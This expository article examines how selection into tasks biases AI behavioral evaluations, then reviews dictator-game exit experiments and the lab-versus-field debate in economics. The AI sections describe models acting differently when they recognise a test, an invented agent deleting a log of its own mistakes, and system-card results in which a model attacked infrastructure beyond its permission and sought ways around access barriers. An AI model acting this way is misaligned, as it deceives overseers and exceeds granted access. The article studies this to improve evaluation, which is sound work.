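# Selection into tasks and the validity of AI behavioral evaluations

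## How an evaluation and a deployment differ in the situations they contain

A behavioral evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model tends to do, rather than what it can do. An evaluator writes a scenario, runs the model in it many times and counts how often the model shows the behavior being tested, such as lying, flattering or breaking a rule. Developers publish these counts when they release a model, and customers, regulators and safety researchers read them as evidence of how the model will behave in use.

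After release, a model ends up in a situation because of its own earlier steps, because a user asked for something, or because software sent the request to it rather than to another model. This process is called selection into tasks. It can make a rate measured in situations that an evaluator assigned too high or too low as a forecast of what happens after release. Economists and psychologists had already measured the same problem in experiments on people.

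### From a test score to a claim about use

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. They released questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. Every question offers three answers: one serves the stated objective, one expresses the tendency under test, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. No answer lets the model leave the matter alone or ask for more information. The format is therefore a pure case of an assigned situation, one in which the evaluator places the model with no way to decline.

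A score on such questions supports some claims better than others. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a measurement, its interpretation and the claim based on it. For example, a researcher can count how often a language model produces harmful output on high-stakes medical questions and interpret the count as an evaluation of the model's safety in that domain. Somebody may then claim that the model is ready for real-world use. The wider the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs. In behavioral evaluations, the gap often arises because the rate comes from scenarios the evaluator picked, while the claim covers whatever scenarios turn up in deployment.

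Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that many evaluations collapse behavior into a single score that depends on the benchmark's mix of situations. In their example, a system that likes red objects must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The same system therefore looks heavily biased on a benchmark full of near-ties and almost unbiased on one full of easy choices.

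### Who or what decides that a situation arises

A situation's selector is whoever or whatever determines that it arises. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. It concluded that the independence of agents in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and that tests before release therefore cannot fully characterize it.

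A model's own choices affect which situations it reaches. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, requests for missing passwords, tokens or access made up 12% of the common reasons for stopping. An agent that stops to ask for a password never reaches the point where it might use one it found in a file without permission. A test that starts with the found password on the screen skips the step at which many runs would have stopped to ask. A model's behavior can also make a situation more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, also covers "dots", always-on agents that work without waiting for a prompt and are therefore more likely to come across new emails, including ones with malicious instructions.

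Users also select the situations an agent faces, and their habits change with experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. On Anthropic's API, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. Users thus leave agents unsupervised more often on hard work than on easy work, so a test of an unsupervised agent on easy work would measure a combination that is less common in practice.

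The remaining selector is the router, software that decides which model or model version handles a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes one that ordinary users notice. Automated checks scan every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and when they detect offensive hacking techniques or certain biology questions, a model from the Opus family answers instead. The checks also cover files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause the switch. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user changes it back. Companies that use the model through the API get no automatic switch unless they set one up. Different models can therefore answer the same toxicology question in different products, and a test of Fable 5 alone on such questions would produce exchanges that many users of the app never have.

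### The deployed rate and two ways to get it wrong

Three quantities connect a test to its use. The entry rate q(s) is how often situation s arises in deployment. The conditional rate p(s) is how often the behavior occurs once s has arisen. The deployed rate is how often the behavior occurs over all use:

deployed rate = Σ q(s) × p(s), summed over all situations s

If one task can contain several situations, q(s) is the number of times s occurs per task, and the sum is the number of incidents per task. The formula is true by definition as long as both quantities come from deployment.

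Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them. Relationship questions made up 12% of the conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were 3% of the total and a third of all sycophantic conversations. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but relationships produced more sycophantic conversations because many more people ask about them.

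An evaluator can get the overall rate of a behavior wrong by giving situations the wrong weights. A benchmark that measured every conditional rate in that study perfectly, but had half its items on relationships, would give a sycophancy rate of about 16% instead of 9%. Safety benchmarks often deliberately depart much further from real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test on difficult conversations, which the company built around cases that existing models handled badly. GPT-5.5 failed the harassment portion about 18% of the time. OpenAI also had the model write a new final reply to each of a set of conversations representative of recent traffic, and estimated from these that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy.

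The two figures differ by a factor of more than 300 but do not contradict each other. If all the violations came from conversations like the difficult ones, and the 18% rate held there, such conversations would make up about 0.3% of traffic. Both conditions are guesses, and OpenAI warns that its estimates from representative traffic are sometimes significantly biased.

The other error can occur even when the weights are right. A label such as "relationship advice" covers many kinds of conversation, and the ones that people choose to start may differ from the ones in the test. In the guidance data, the sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back against the model and 9% where the user did not. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains. A test of single questions would have the correct label but no pushback, so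 it would miss the conversations in which sycophancy is twice as common. Anthropic attributes the difference to pressure on the model. Conversations with pushback may well differ in other ways too, but this hardly matters for a forecast, because the test leaves them out whatever the cause.

An evaluator can split the label, here into conversations with and without pushback, so that the problem is again how much weight to give each category. This works for differences the evaluator can see, but not for differences in the model, such as whether a particular run happens to be inclined to misbehave, because no description of the scenario includes them.

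The two errors add up exactly. Write g(s) for the evaluator's guess at the entry rate and a(s) for the rate in the assigned test, so that the forecast is Σ g(s) × a(s). Then:

forecast − deployed rate = Σ [g(s) − q(s)] × a(s) + Σ q(s) × [a(s) − p(s)]

The sum with g(s) − q(s) is the weighting error. The sum with a(s) − p(s) is the error from treating assigned and chosen cases as alike. The two errors can have opposite signs and cancel, so a forecast can be correct even when both parts of it are wrong. Selection bias, the error that results when the selected cases differ from the measured ones, can contribute to both errors.

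### An invented example

Suppose a company's coding agent carries out a million tasks. In 200 of them, it opens a folder containing a log of its mistakes and is able to delete the log. An evaluator starts the agent in such a folder and finds that it deletes the log in 30% of runs. The evaluator therefore forecasts 200 × 30%, or 60 deletions.

Runs of the same model differ because tasks vary in their details and the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the agent opens the folder mainly in runs where it is already inclined to hide a mistake. The 200 cases are then mostly bad runs, and a conditional rate of 90% gives 180 deletions. Or suppose that whatever inclines the agent to delete the log also makes it hand the folder over to the user instead of opening it. The runs that reach the scenario are then mostly harmless, and a rate of 3% gives 6 deletions. Finally, an agent inclined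 to cover its tracks might look for logs in tasks that gave it no reason to, so that 2,000 tasks reach the scenario instead of 200.

| Case (all figures invented) | Tasks that reach the scenario | Conditional rate | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the assigned test | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Agent enters mainly when inclined to delete | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Agent steers away when inclined to delete | 200 | 3% | 6 |
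| Agent enters when inclined and seeks the scenario out | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |

The forecast in the bottom row is 1,740 deletions too low. Wrong weights account for 540 of the shortfall, and the wrong conditional rate accounts for the other 1,200.

The rates of 90% and 3% require strong preferences about when to open the folder. The calculations here assume that the agent is inclined to delete in 30% of cases and that it deletes always and only when inclined. For a 90% rate, it must be 21 times as likely to open the folder when inclined as when not, and for a 3% rate, about 14 times as likely when not inclined as when inclined. Milder preferences still change the count considerably. If the agent is twice as likely to open the folder when inclined as when not, the conditional rate is 46% and there are 92 deletions, compared with 18% and 35 deletions if it is half as likely.

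More generally, let each case have a chance e of entry and a chance r of misbehavior after entry. If the evaluator draws test cases evenly from the whole population, the assigned test measures the average of r. The rate among chosen cases is the average of e × r divided by the average of e. This is higher than the average of r when e and r are positively correlated and lower when they are negatively correlated. An evaluator who knows only the 30% does not know the sign of that correlation, and so cannot tell the direction or size of the bias.

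Running the same test more times narrows the uncertainty around the measured rate but does not reduce any gap between that rate and the rate in deployment. Two agents can both delete the log in exactly 30% of assigned runs, even if in deployment one enters the scenario at random and the other enters it only when inclined to delete the log.

### External validity and evaluation awareness

A result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions in which a researcher obtained it. NIST, the United States standards agency, uses the term in this sense in its guidance on models that cheat in evaluations. If a model finds the answers to a benchmark online, its score no longer indicates how well it would do on problems whose answers are not online. Selection can also threaten external validity, even when no model cheats and the scenario is fully realistic.

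Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, has received more attention. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the evidence for it and the attempts to reduce it, such as making test environments more like deployment. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the effect as the rate of a behavior when the context looks like a test, minus its rate on the same task when the context looks like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the difference is minus 20 percentage points, so the rate in deployment is 25%. They distinguish this effect from a change in the inputs themselves. Selection can change the mix of cases even when the model's response to any given case stays the same.

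Selection into tasks and recognition of tests can each occur without the other. Suppose the agent in the invented example cannot tell a test from real work and would treat any given log, in any given run, the same in both. It could still open the folder mainly when inclined to delete, and the forecast of 60 would still fall short of 180. Now suppose a mail system passes every incoming message to a model, so that no model, user or router chooses what the model reads. The test messages are a fair sample of the real ones, but the model leaks private data in 3% of test runs, because it recognizes them as tests, and in 30% of real runs. A more realistic test would help with the mail system but not with the agent, which would require data on when it opens the folder or a statistical correction.

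The two can also combine. A model that suspects a test may choose not to open the folder, and an evaluator who then finds few deletions cannot tell whether the model resisted the temptation or avoided it.

### Whether a behavior is possible and how often it occurs

Some uses of an evaluation don't need an entry rate. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish existence claims, that a model can do something under the observed condition, from prevalence claims, about how common the behavior is. In a stress test, which is meant to support an existence claim, the evaluator makes the scenario as tempting or as difficult as possible to find out whether the model will ever show the behavior. One clear case is enough to establish that it will.

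OpenAI ran a test of this kind on the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden token. The testers planted a second token in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of cases. This shows that the model would leave its assigned target when the legitimate route was blocked, regardless of how often customers set impossible hacking problems. GPT-6 Astra made no such attack, but this is weaker evidence that it would stay on its assigned target. As OpenAI notes, the test covered only two planted services in one unusual setting, and the model may find other openings elsewhere.

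Comparisons between models fall in between. In another test from the same system card, each run begins just after the agent has hit a barrier, such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better at barriers of that sort, but not that it gets around fewer of them in total, because the test does not measure how often each model runs into one. If both rates carried over to real work, Astra would need to hit barriers about 3.4 times as often as Sol to lose its advantage. That may be unlikely for two models from one developer doing similar work, but this test cannot rule it out.

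Stress tests are sometimes used to set an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 30% of the worst cases an evaluator can devise, 30% is usually a safe limit for its rate across all use. Even the 1,800 deletions in the invented example amount to only 0.18% of a million tasks. But the limit can be too low for a specific situation, as in that example, where the conditional rate was 90%. A 30% limit also doesn't help an operator decide whether to prepare for six incidents or 1,800.

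Forecasting how often a behavior will occur therefore requires the entry rate as well as a conditional rate that holds for chosen cases. OpenAI's tests concerning users under 18 concentrate on difficult cases, and the company warns against reading the scores as estimates of how common failures are in everyday use. Such estimates require records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for example, uses past ChatGPT conversations.

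## Laboratory experiments in which people could avoid a choice

Economists have studied avoidance by letting people opt out of a simple game about sharing money. Students who had to play gave away about a fifth of the money. When students could leave at no cost, average giving fell by 40% in Berkeley and by 69% in Barcelona. The researchers recorded both who stayed and what they gave, so the results also show how much of the drop came from students leaving and how much from changes in giving among those who stayed.

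### The dictator game

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money, often $10. The dictator decides how much to pass on to another participant, the recipient, who starts with nothing and must accept the amount given. Neither learns who the other is. They play only once, so the recipient cannot punish or reward the dictator for the decision.

A dictator interested only in money would keep it all, but many give some away. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) puts the average gift in earlier studies at 20 to 30% of the money. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of research on such games, reports that the most common choices are to give nothing and to give exactly half.

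Since the rules remove any strategic reason to give, economists treated the gift as a measure of generosity. They explained it with theories in which people have preferences about how much money each player ends up with, for instance because they dislike inequality. Capraro and colleagues call these preferences outcome-based.

The experimenter put the dictator in this situation, and this reading does not account for that. A gift shows what someone does with $10 and a waiting recipient, but not whether that person would have preferred to avoid the choice.

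Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 telephone study of white liberals and conservatives. A caller whose accent suggested that he was African American said he had dialed the wrong number with his last dime, then asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Counting only the answers to his request would have made the liberals look more helpful than they were.

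### Paying to leave unnoticed

In the first study by Dana and colleagues, 40 dictators each divided $10 in whole dollars between themselves and a recipient. The dictators were students at Carnegie Mellon University who had come to do an unrelated task. Before the recipients had heard about any game, the experimenter handed each dictator a second sheet, which offered $9 to leave the game instead of carrying out the division. If the dictator accepted, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. Leaving saved no time, and it could not spare the dictators the trouble of deciding, because they had already chosen a division.

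If people cared only about how much money each person ends up with, nobody would take the $9. A selfish dictator does better by keeping all $10, and a generous one by keeping $9 and giving away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 took it, and 9 of those 11 had planned to give something. A dictator who had planned to give $5 gained $4 by leaving but could have gained $5 by staying and giving nothing, so leaving unnoticed cost $1.

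These dictators may have left for reasons unrelated to what the recipient would know. They may have felt that leaving freed them of responsibility, preferred to have no choice to make, or assumed that the experimenter wanted them to use the exit. The second study tested these explanations with 45 new dictators. Of these, 21 played the standard game and 24 played a private version, in which a note told the recipient that any gift was an additional payment for taking part, so the recipient never knew that anybody had shared. All three explanations predict the same exit rate in both games, but 9 of the 21 dictators left the standard game and 1 of the 24 left the private game.

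Over both studies, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give in the standard game left it, as did 3 of the 18 who had planned to keep everything. Dana and colleagues account for both kinds of exit with a formula adapted from a model of tipping taxi drivers:

satisfaction = X − m − a × |l − m|

Here X is the money available, m is the gift, l is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a is the dictator's sensitivity to that expectation. Suppose l is $5. Giving $5 is worth 5, and keeping everything is worth 10 − 5a. Leaving with $9 is worth 9, because a recipient who has heard nothing expects nothing. If a is above 1, the dictator gives $5 when there is no exit and leaves when there is one. If a is between 0.2 and 1, the dictator keeps all $10 when there is no exit but still leaves with $9 when there is one.

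The formula cannot be the whole explanation, because it implies that anyone who would give more than a dollar would rather leave, and 26 of the 43 givers stayed. Dana and colleagues accept that some dictators care about the recipient's welfare.

A single offer of $9 shows only who would pay a dollar to avoid playing. *Is generosity involuntary?* (Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2007) measured each person's exit price, the lowest payment they would accept instead of playing. In Stockholm, 119 students decided how to divide 100 Swedish kronor, about $14, and then named their price. The experimenter drew a payment at random. If it was at least as high as the student's price, the student received the drawn amount and did not play. Otherwise the division went ahead. The stated price affected whether a student left but not how much the student then received, so students had nothing to gain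 by misstating it.

The average price was 82% of the money at stake. Anyone who cares only about the final sums should demand at least 100 kronor, because a dictator can keep 100 by playing and giving nothing. Only 36% of the students named prices that fit such preferences, whether selfish or social.

### Leaving at no cost

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, let people opt out of a dictator game without losing any money. Their first experiment had 336 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, half of them dictators. Their longer working paper, *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences* (2006), gives the procedure. The other participants went to an adjacent area to fill in a questionnaire and knew nothing about a game. Some dictators had to play. Others received two envelopes, marked "participate" and "don't participate",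 and opened one. Those who participated divided 10 euros or dollars with a recipient, who then came back and heard an explanation. Those who did not participate kept the full 10, and nobody told the recipient anything.

Letting dictators leave reduced average giving from 1.87 to 0.58 euros in Barcelona and from $2.00 to $1.21 in Berkeley, counting those who left as giving nothing. The share of dictators who left was 72% in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley.

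These figures imply that the dictators who stayed gave about 2.07 euros and $2.42 on average, slightly more than the averages in the compulsory game. The drop therefore occurred because dictators left, not because those who stayed gave less. An observer who saw only the games that took place would have found the usual level of generosity and not known that half or more of the dictators had left.

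The prices from Stockholm imply an even larger effect. Lazear and colleagues calculate that if leaving had paid the full 100 kronor, only 18 of the 119 students would have stayed, and average giving would have fallen from 27.15 to 5.16 kronor. They assume that students whose price was exactly 100, and who would have been indifferent, all leave. If all of those students stayed instead, average giving would still be only about 8 kronor.

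Whether a dictator could leave predicted the gift better than the dictator's gender, social background, field of study or record of donating to charity. The effect also persisted in an experiment that gave dictators a stronger reason to share. The future recipient first decided whether to share $2 with the future dictator, without knowing that a second game would follow. Among dictators who had received $1, 88% shared something when they had to play and 65% when they could leave. In ordinary games at Berkeley, the figures were 64% and 38%. Receiving the $1 raised both rates but hardly changed the gap between them.

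When the other person had kept the whole $2, a fifth of the dictators who could leave chose to play and then gave nothing. Leaving would have paid them just as much, but they had a reason to stay, because playing ensured that the other person found out the dictator had given nothing.

### Willing, reluctant and non-sharers

Lazear and colleagues classify people by whether they give in the compulsory game and whether they would enter it if leaving paid the same. Willing sharers give something and prefer to play, reluctant sharers give something but prefer to leave, and non-sharers never give. These labels don't specify a motive. A willing sharer may care about the recipient or enjoy feeling generous, and a reluctant sharer may act from guilt, shame or social pressure.

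The compulsory game cannot separate willing from reluctant sharers. Let v(m) be the value to a dictator of giving m dollars in the game, and let k be the value of having $10 outside it. A dictator who has to play picks the m with the highest v(m). Any fixed discomfort at being in the game lowers every v(m) by the same amount, so the best gift stays the same. A dictator who can choose whether to play compares the highest v(m) with k, so the discomfort can change that choice. Two people who each give $3 can therefore differ by any amount in how much they dislike being in the game, and repeating the compulsory game will not reveal the difference.

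An exit rate alone does not show how many people are reluctant sharers either. Someone who would have kept all $10 anyway earns the same by leaving, and may leave for no particular reason. The second experiment by Lazear and colleagues, in Pittsburgh, therefore had the same 94 dictators play a compulsory $10 game and then decide again with a free exit. The proportion who shared fell from 74% when they had to play to 30% when they could leave. So at least 44% of them, or about three in five of those who shared at first, gave something in the first game and nothing in the second. A few of these may have stayed and kept everything, which fits none of the three types, but the rest were reluctant sharers.

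### Paying people to enter and charging them

After these two decisions, Lazear and colleagues began to pay people to play. They raised the sum to be divided with each decision, while people who left still received $10. The table shows the results for the 48 dictators in the version without anonymity.

| Money in the game | Share who played | Average gift, all dictators | Average gift, those who played |
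|---|---|---|---|
| $10, no exit | 100% | $2.92 | $2.92 |
| $10, free exit | 38% | $1.17 | $3.11 |
| $11 | 58% | $1.51 | $2.59 |
| $13 | 73% | $2.07 | $2.84 |
| $16 | 90% | $3.21 | $3.58 |
| $20 | 100% | $4.53 | $4.53 |

The subsidy increased total giving because more people played. But a $1 subsidy reduced the average gift among those who played from $3.11 to $2.59. In the version with anonymity, the same subsidy reduced it from $2.68 to $1.92.

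The subsidy mostly attracted people who gave little. Someone who gives $1 under pressure can enter an $11 game and still keep $10, the same amount as for leaving, while someone who gives $5 would keep only $6. All the reluctant sharers who had given $1.25 or less at first were back in the game by the fourth decision. At a given subsidy, a reluctant sharer who had given $5 in the initial compulsory game was about 33 percentage points less likely to enter than one who had given $1.

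Non-sharers should also enter for any subsidy, since they can keep all of it, but only 61% entered at the first subsidy. This suggests that some of them disliked refusing to give, so the non-sharers probably include people who feel pressure to share but resist it.

The subsidies also cost more than they added to gifts. Compared with the free exit, adding a dollar to the game cost 58 cents per dictator and increased the average gift by 34 cents. Adding $10 increased it by $3.36.

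Charging for entry had the opposite effect on who played. In an experiment reported only in the working paper, Lazear and colleagues offered dictators $11 to leave a $10 game. Only 12 of 54 played. They gave $3.50 on average, compared with $2.21 in the compulsory game, although average giving across all 54 dictators fell to 78 cents. Twelve is a small sample, but the Stockholm experiment showed the same pattern. The six students there who would have turned down 150 kronor to play a 100-kronor game gave 49 kronor on average.

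The average gift among people who choose to play can be lower or higher than in the compulsory game, depending on how much it costs to enter.

### Other explanations

In the second experiment, every dictator faced the decisions in the same order, with the compulsory game first and the subsidies rising. People who had already given once may have felt they had done their share. But the first experiment compared separate groups, so order cannot explain its results. Average giving in the second experiment fell by 55% when people could opt out, from $2.68 to about $1.19, a drop between those in Berkeley and Barcelona. Order may have contributed, but there is no sign that it produced most of the effect.

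Order is a greater concern for the subsidy result, because only the second experiment varied the subsidy. To isolate the change in who entered, Lazear and colleagues assumed that everyone who came back gave the same amount as in the compulsory game. On that assumption, a subsidy still reduced the average gift among entrants by about 90 cents, so a decline in people's generosity from round to round cannot explain the result. People might still have become more willing to enter because they were tired of refusing.

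The Stockholm data do not have this problem, because each student named a single price. If leaving had paid 90 kronor instead of 100, 44 students would have played instead of 18, and their average gift would have fallen from 34 to 22 kronor. Most of the 26 additional players had probably named a price of exactly 100, as a purely selfish person would, so this drop is largely due to people who gave little or nothing.

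Another limitation is that in the experiments of both Dana and colleagues and Lazear and colleagues, recipients never learned about the game if the dictator left. The experiments therefore measured the appeal of an exit that nobody notices. The private game suggests that this secrecy was most of the attraction, because dictators hardly ever paid to leave when the recipient would not find out either way. If recipients had been told that the other person had declined to play, leaving would have spared the dictator much less, so the large exit rates should not carry over to situations in which a refusal is visible.

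All these participants were students or came from university subject pools, and the size of the effect varied between cities, but there is some evidence from other people. *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?* (Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant, 2012) studied a Swedish grocery chain that was replacing the machines that refund deposits on cans and bottles. The new machines had an extra button for giving the refund to charity. Shoppers could ignore it and take their money, but in more than 180 stores, the value of returned containers fell in the month the new machine arrived and fell further over the following months. Because the data cover stores, not individual shoppers, they cannot show whether people went elsewhere or kept their empties at home. Experiments on door-to-door fundraising also included people who were not students.

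The most serious objection is that an exit may change people's view of what is acceptable. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by the economist John List in which the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something. List then allowed a second group to take $1 from the recipient as well. Only 20% took the dollar, but giving nothing became the most common choice, so the option also affected people who didn't use it. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) asked in *Give and Take in Dictator Games* whether such options signal who is entitled to the money. Research on the question continues, and Abraham and Krčál (2026) begin *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* from the finding that giving is very sensitive to the possibility of taking.

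People offered the chance to leave with $10 might likewise infer that keeping $10 is fine. Some of the people whom Lazear and colleagues call reluctant sharers may not have objected to the compulsory game. They may have given because they thought they were supposed to, and stopped when the option to leave made them think otherwise.

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured such views directly. They had 199 people rate how socially appropriate each action in a dictator game was, and paid a bonus for matching the most common rating in the session, so that people would report the shared view instead of their own. On a scale from −1 to 1, keeping all $10 scored −0.80 and an even split scored 0.87. Assuming that people value both money and appropriateness, Krupka and Weber could use the ratings for each version of the game to explain much of the variation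 in giving between versions, including the ones with exits.

On this account, people may leave even if they think leaving is slightly wrong. For someone who values each point on the scale at $4, an even split in the compulsory game is worth $5 + $4 × 0.87 = $8.48, and keeping everything is worth $10 − $4 × 0.80 = $6.80, so this person splits the money. Leaving with $10 is worth more than $8.48 if leaving is rated above −0.38. This person would therefore leave even if everybody considered it "somewhat socially inappropriate", which scores −0.33.

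In the private game, all thirteen dictators who had planned to give turned down the offer of $9 to exit. This is some evidence against the idea that offering an exit is enough to make people feel free to use it. But these dictators gave even though the recipient would never know, so they had the least reason to want a way out.

On either account, the compulsory game overstates what the same people would give if they could leave quietly. The accounts differ about other exits. If reluctant sharers dislike being asked, they will look for a way out even when nobody offers one, as the liberals did when they hung up on the stranded driver. If they leave because being offered an exit makes leaving seem permitted, the effect will depend on how the experimenter presents the exit, and few people will take one they consider shameful.

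## Field experiments and the dispute over what laboratory results show

Most people in the exit experiments were student volunteers, and they knew that researchers would record their decisions. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argued that such experiments can overstate how generous people are elsewhere. Their article started a long dispute among economists about how far laboratory results hold outside the laboratory.

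People in this dispute often mix two meanings of "selection". Selection into a study determines who takes part in research, such as which students answer an advertisement. Selection into a situation determines who faces the circumstances being studied, such as who opens the door to a fundraiser. Even if a study's participants are perfectly representative, the researcher may put them in a situation most would have avoided.

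### Levitt and List's argument

Levitt and List do not deny that people care about others. Their claim is that a laboratory changes how strongly people act on that concern. In their model, the value to a person of taking an action a is

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the value of the money the person ends up with. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on the stakes v, the strength n of the social norm against the action, and the scrutiny s of the person. Keeping all the money in a dictator game gives the highest W but lowers M, and lowers it further as scrutiny increases. The model therefore predicts that people will give more when a researcher is watching than when nobody is. It also predicts that they will usually give a smaller share as the stakes rise.

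Some of the evidence for this comes from laboratories. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 dictators gave at least $3 of their $10 under the usual procedure, but only 12 of 77 did when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. In another experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% of the money to 20%. Cooperation in the same game also varies widely depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game.

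Their main field evidence is an experiment List ran with sports card dealers. In a gift exchange game, a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality, so a seller who cares only about money provides the lowest quality at any price. List had experienced dealers play an abstract version in a laboratory and then a version with real baseball cards, whose condition an untrained buyer cannot judge. In both, buyers who offered more got better quality. List then sent buyers who were secretly working for him to dealers on the floor of a card show. There, dealers provided high quality only when their reputation depended on it. When a buyer could not have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, the price had little relation to the quality.

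Levitt and List discuss both selection into a study and selection into a situation. They suspect that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative and eager for approval, in which case laboratory measures of generosity would be upper limits. They also expect people with strong concern for others to stay out of financial markets and hire agents to trade for them. Under a separate heading about the limited options that experimenters allow, they cite the exit experiments of Lazear and colleagues and observe that panhandlers receive less when passersby can cross the road.

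They do not claim that the bias is always in the same direction. Students may be less generous than the people who become clergy or public defenders, and someone choosing in front of their own children may be under more scrutiny than any experimenter can apply.

### The case for laboratory control

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, replied that economists need controlled conditions to identify causes. Heckman had shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for work on selection. If a firm pays more and its staff work harder, they may be returning a favor. But the firm may also have attracted more productive people, or the staff may be protecting their reputations. An experimenter can rule out these explanations one at a time, and can observe effort, which firms often cannot.

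Falk and Heckman also deny that field data are inherently more realistic. They write any outcome as a function of all its causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Here Y might be a worker's effort and X₁ the wage. The other causes include who takes part, how much money is involved and who is watching. In general, the effect of changing X₁ depends on the values of the other causes. It is the same everywhere only if Y is the sum of a linear function of X₁ and a function of the other causes. An experiment at a card show measures the effect with the other causes at the values they have there, so somebody who wants to know about a factory has no obvious reason to trust it over a laboratory experiment.

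A situation that people can avoid fails this condition, because total giving is the number of people who enter multiplied by their average gift. Suppose that asking people aloud for money raises the average gift among those who hear the request by 40%. If everyone has to listen, total giving also rises by 40%. If the request causes half of them to leave, and those who leave are typical of the group, total giving falls by 30% (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). A laboratory experiment in which everyone had to listen would therefore give the wrong direction for the effect as well as the wrong size.

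This example is a problem for the most popular compromise in the dispute, set out in Kessler and Vesterlund's *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015). They argue that most experiments aim to find the direction of an effect, not its magnitude. In early auction experiments, for instance, public information about an item's value lowered the seller's revenue. Kessler and Vesterlund expect the size of that effect to differ between students and oil executives, but not the direction. They quote Levitt and List as agreeing that such qualitative findings probably generalize. This holds only if no difference between the laboratory and the field reverses the effect, and the freedom to leave can reverse it. Even when the direction generalizes, a forecast of how often people will do something requires the magnitude.

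Falk and Heckman also answer the objections one by one. On stakes, they point to a gift exchange experiment in which people still reciprocated when they could earn the equivalent of three months' income. On scrutiny, they note that other people observe many decisions outside the laboratory too, and that experimenters can vary how anonymous participants are. On self-selection, they note that researchers can record participants' backgrounds and personalities, and that field experiments also lose people who refuse or drop out. This last answer addresses who joins a study, but not people who would have avoided the situation being studied. A laboratory can study those people too, as Dana and colleagues did by letting participants pay a dollar to leave.

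### How closely laboratory and field results agree

Colin Camerer wrote the longest reply, *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015). According to Kessler and Vesterlund, who worked from an earlier version, Camerer separates a policy view of experiments from a scientific one. Someone choosing a policy needs results that hold in a particular place, but for someone looking for general principles, it doesn't matter whether the laboratory matches any given field setting. Kessler and Vesterlund object that a principle is general only if it applies in other places with similar features.

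Camerer claims that experimenters can relax most of the artificial features of a laboratory, and that there is no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a specific setting fail to generalize to it. He reanalyzed the data on card dealers, focusing on the part he considered the closest match between laboratory and field, and found that some of the differences were only marginally significant. List and a co-author replied that this discarded hundreds of observations, including those from before the dealers had heard that buyers would soon be able to have cards graded. In that period, dealers at the show gave nothing extra for a higher price. Both sides agree that, at the same prices, the dealers delivered lower quality at the show than in the laboratory.

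A laboratory experiment can get the average level of a behavior wrong and still rank people correctly, and part of the disagreement is about which of these it needs to get right. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier studied students at the University of Zurich, which regularly asks its students to support two social funds. Some of the students also made donations to the same funds in an experiment. Generosity in the experiment was correlated with generosity outside it. Yet students who gave the funds nothing in the two years after the experiment had given them more than half of their experimental money, so a forecast of donations based on the experiment would have been far too high.

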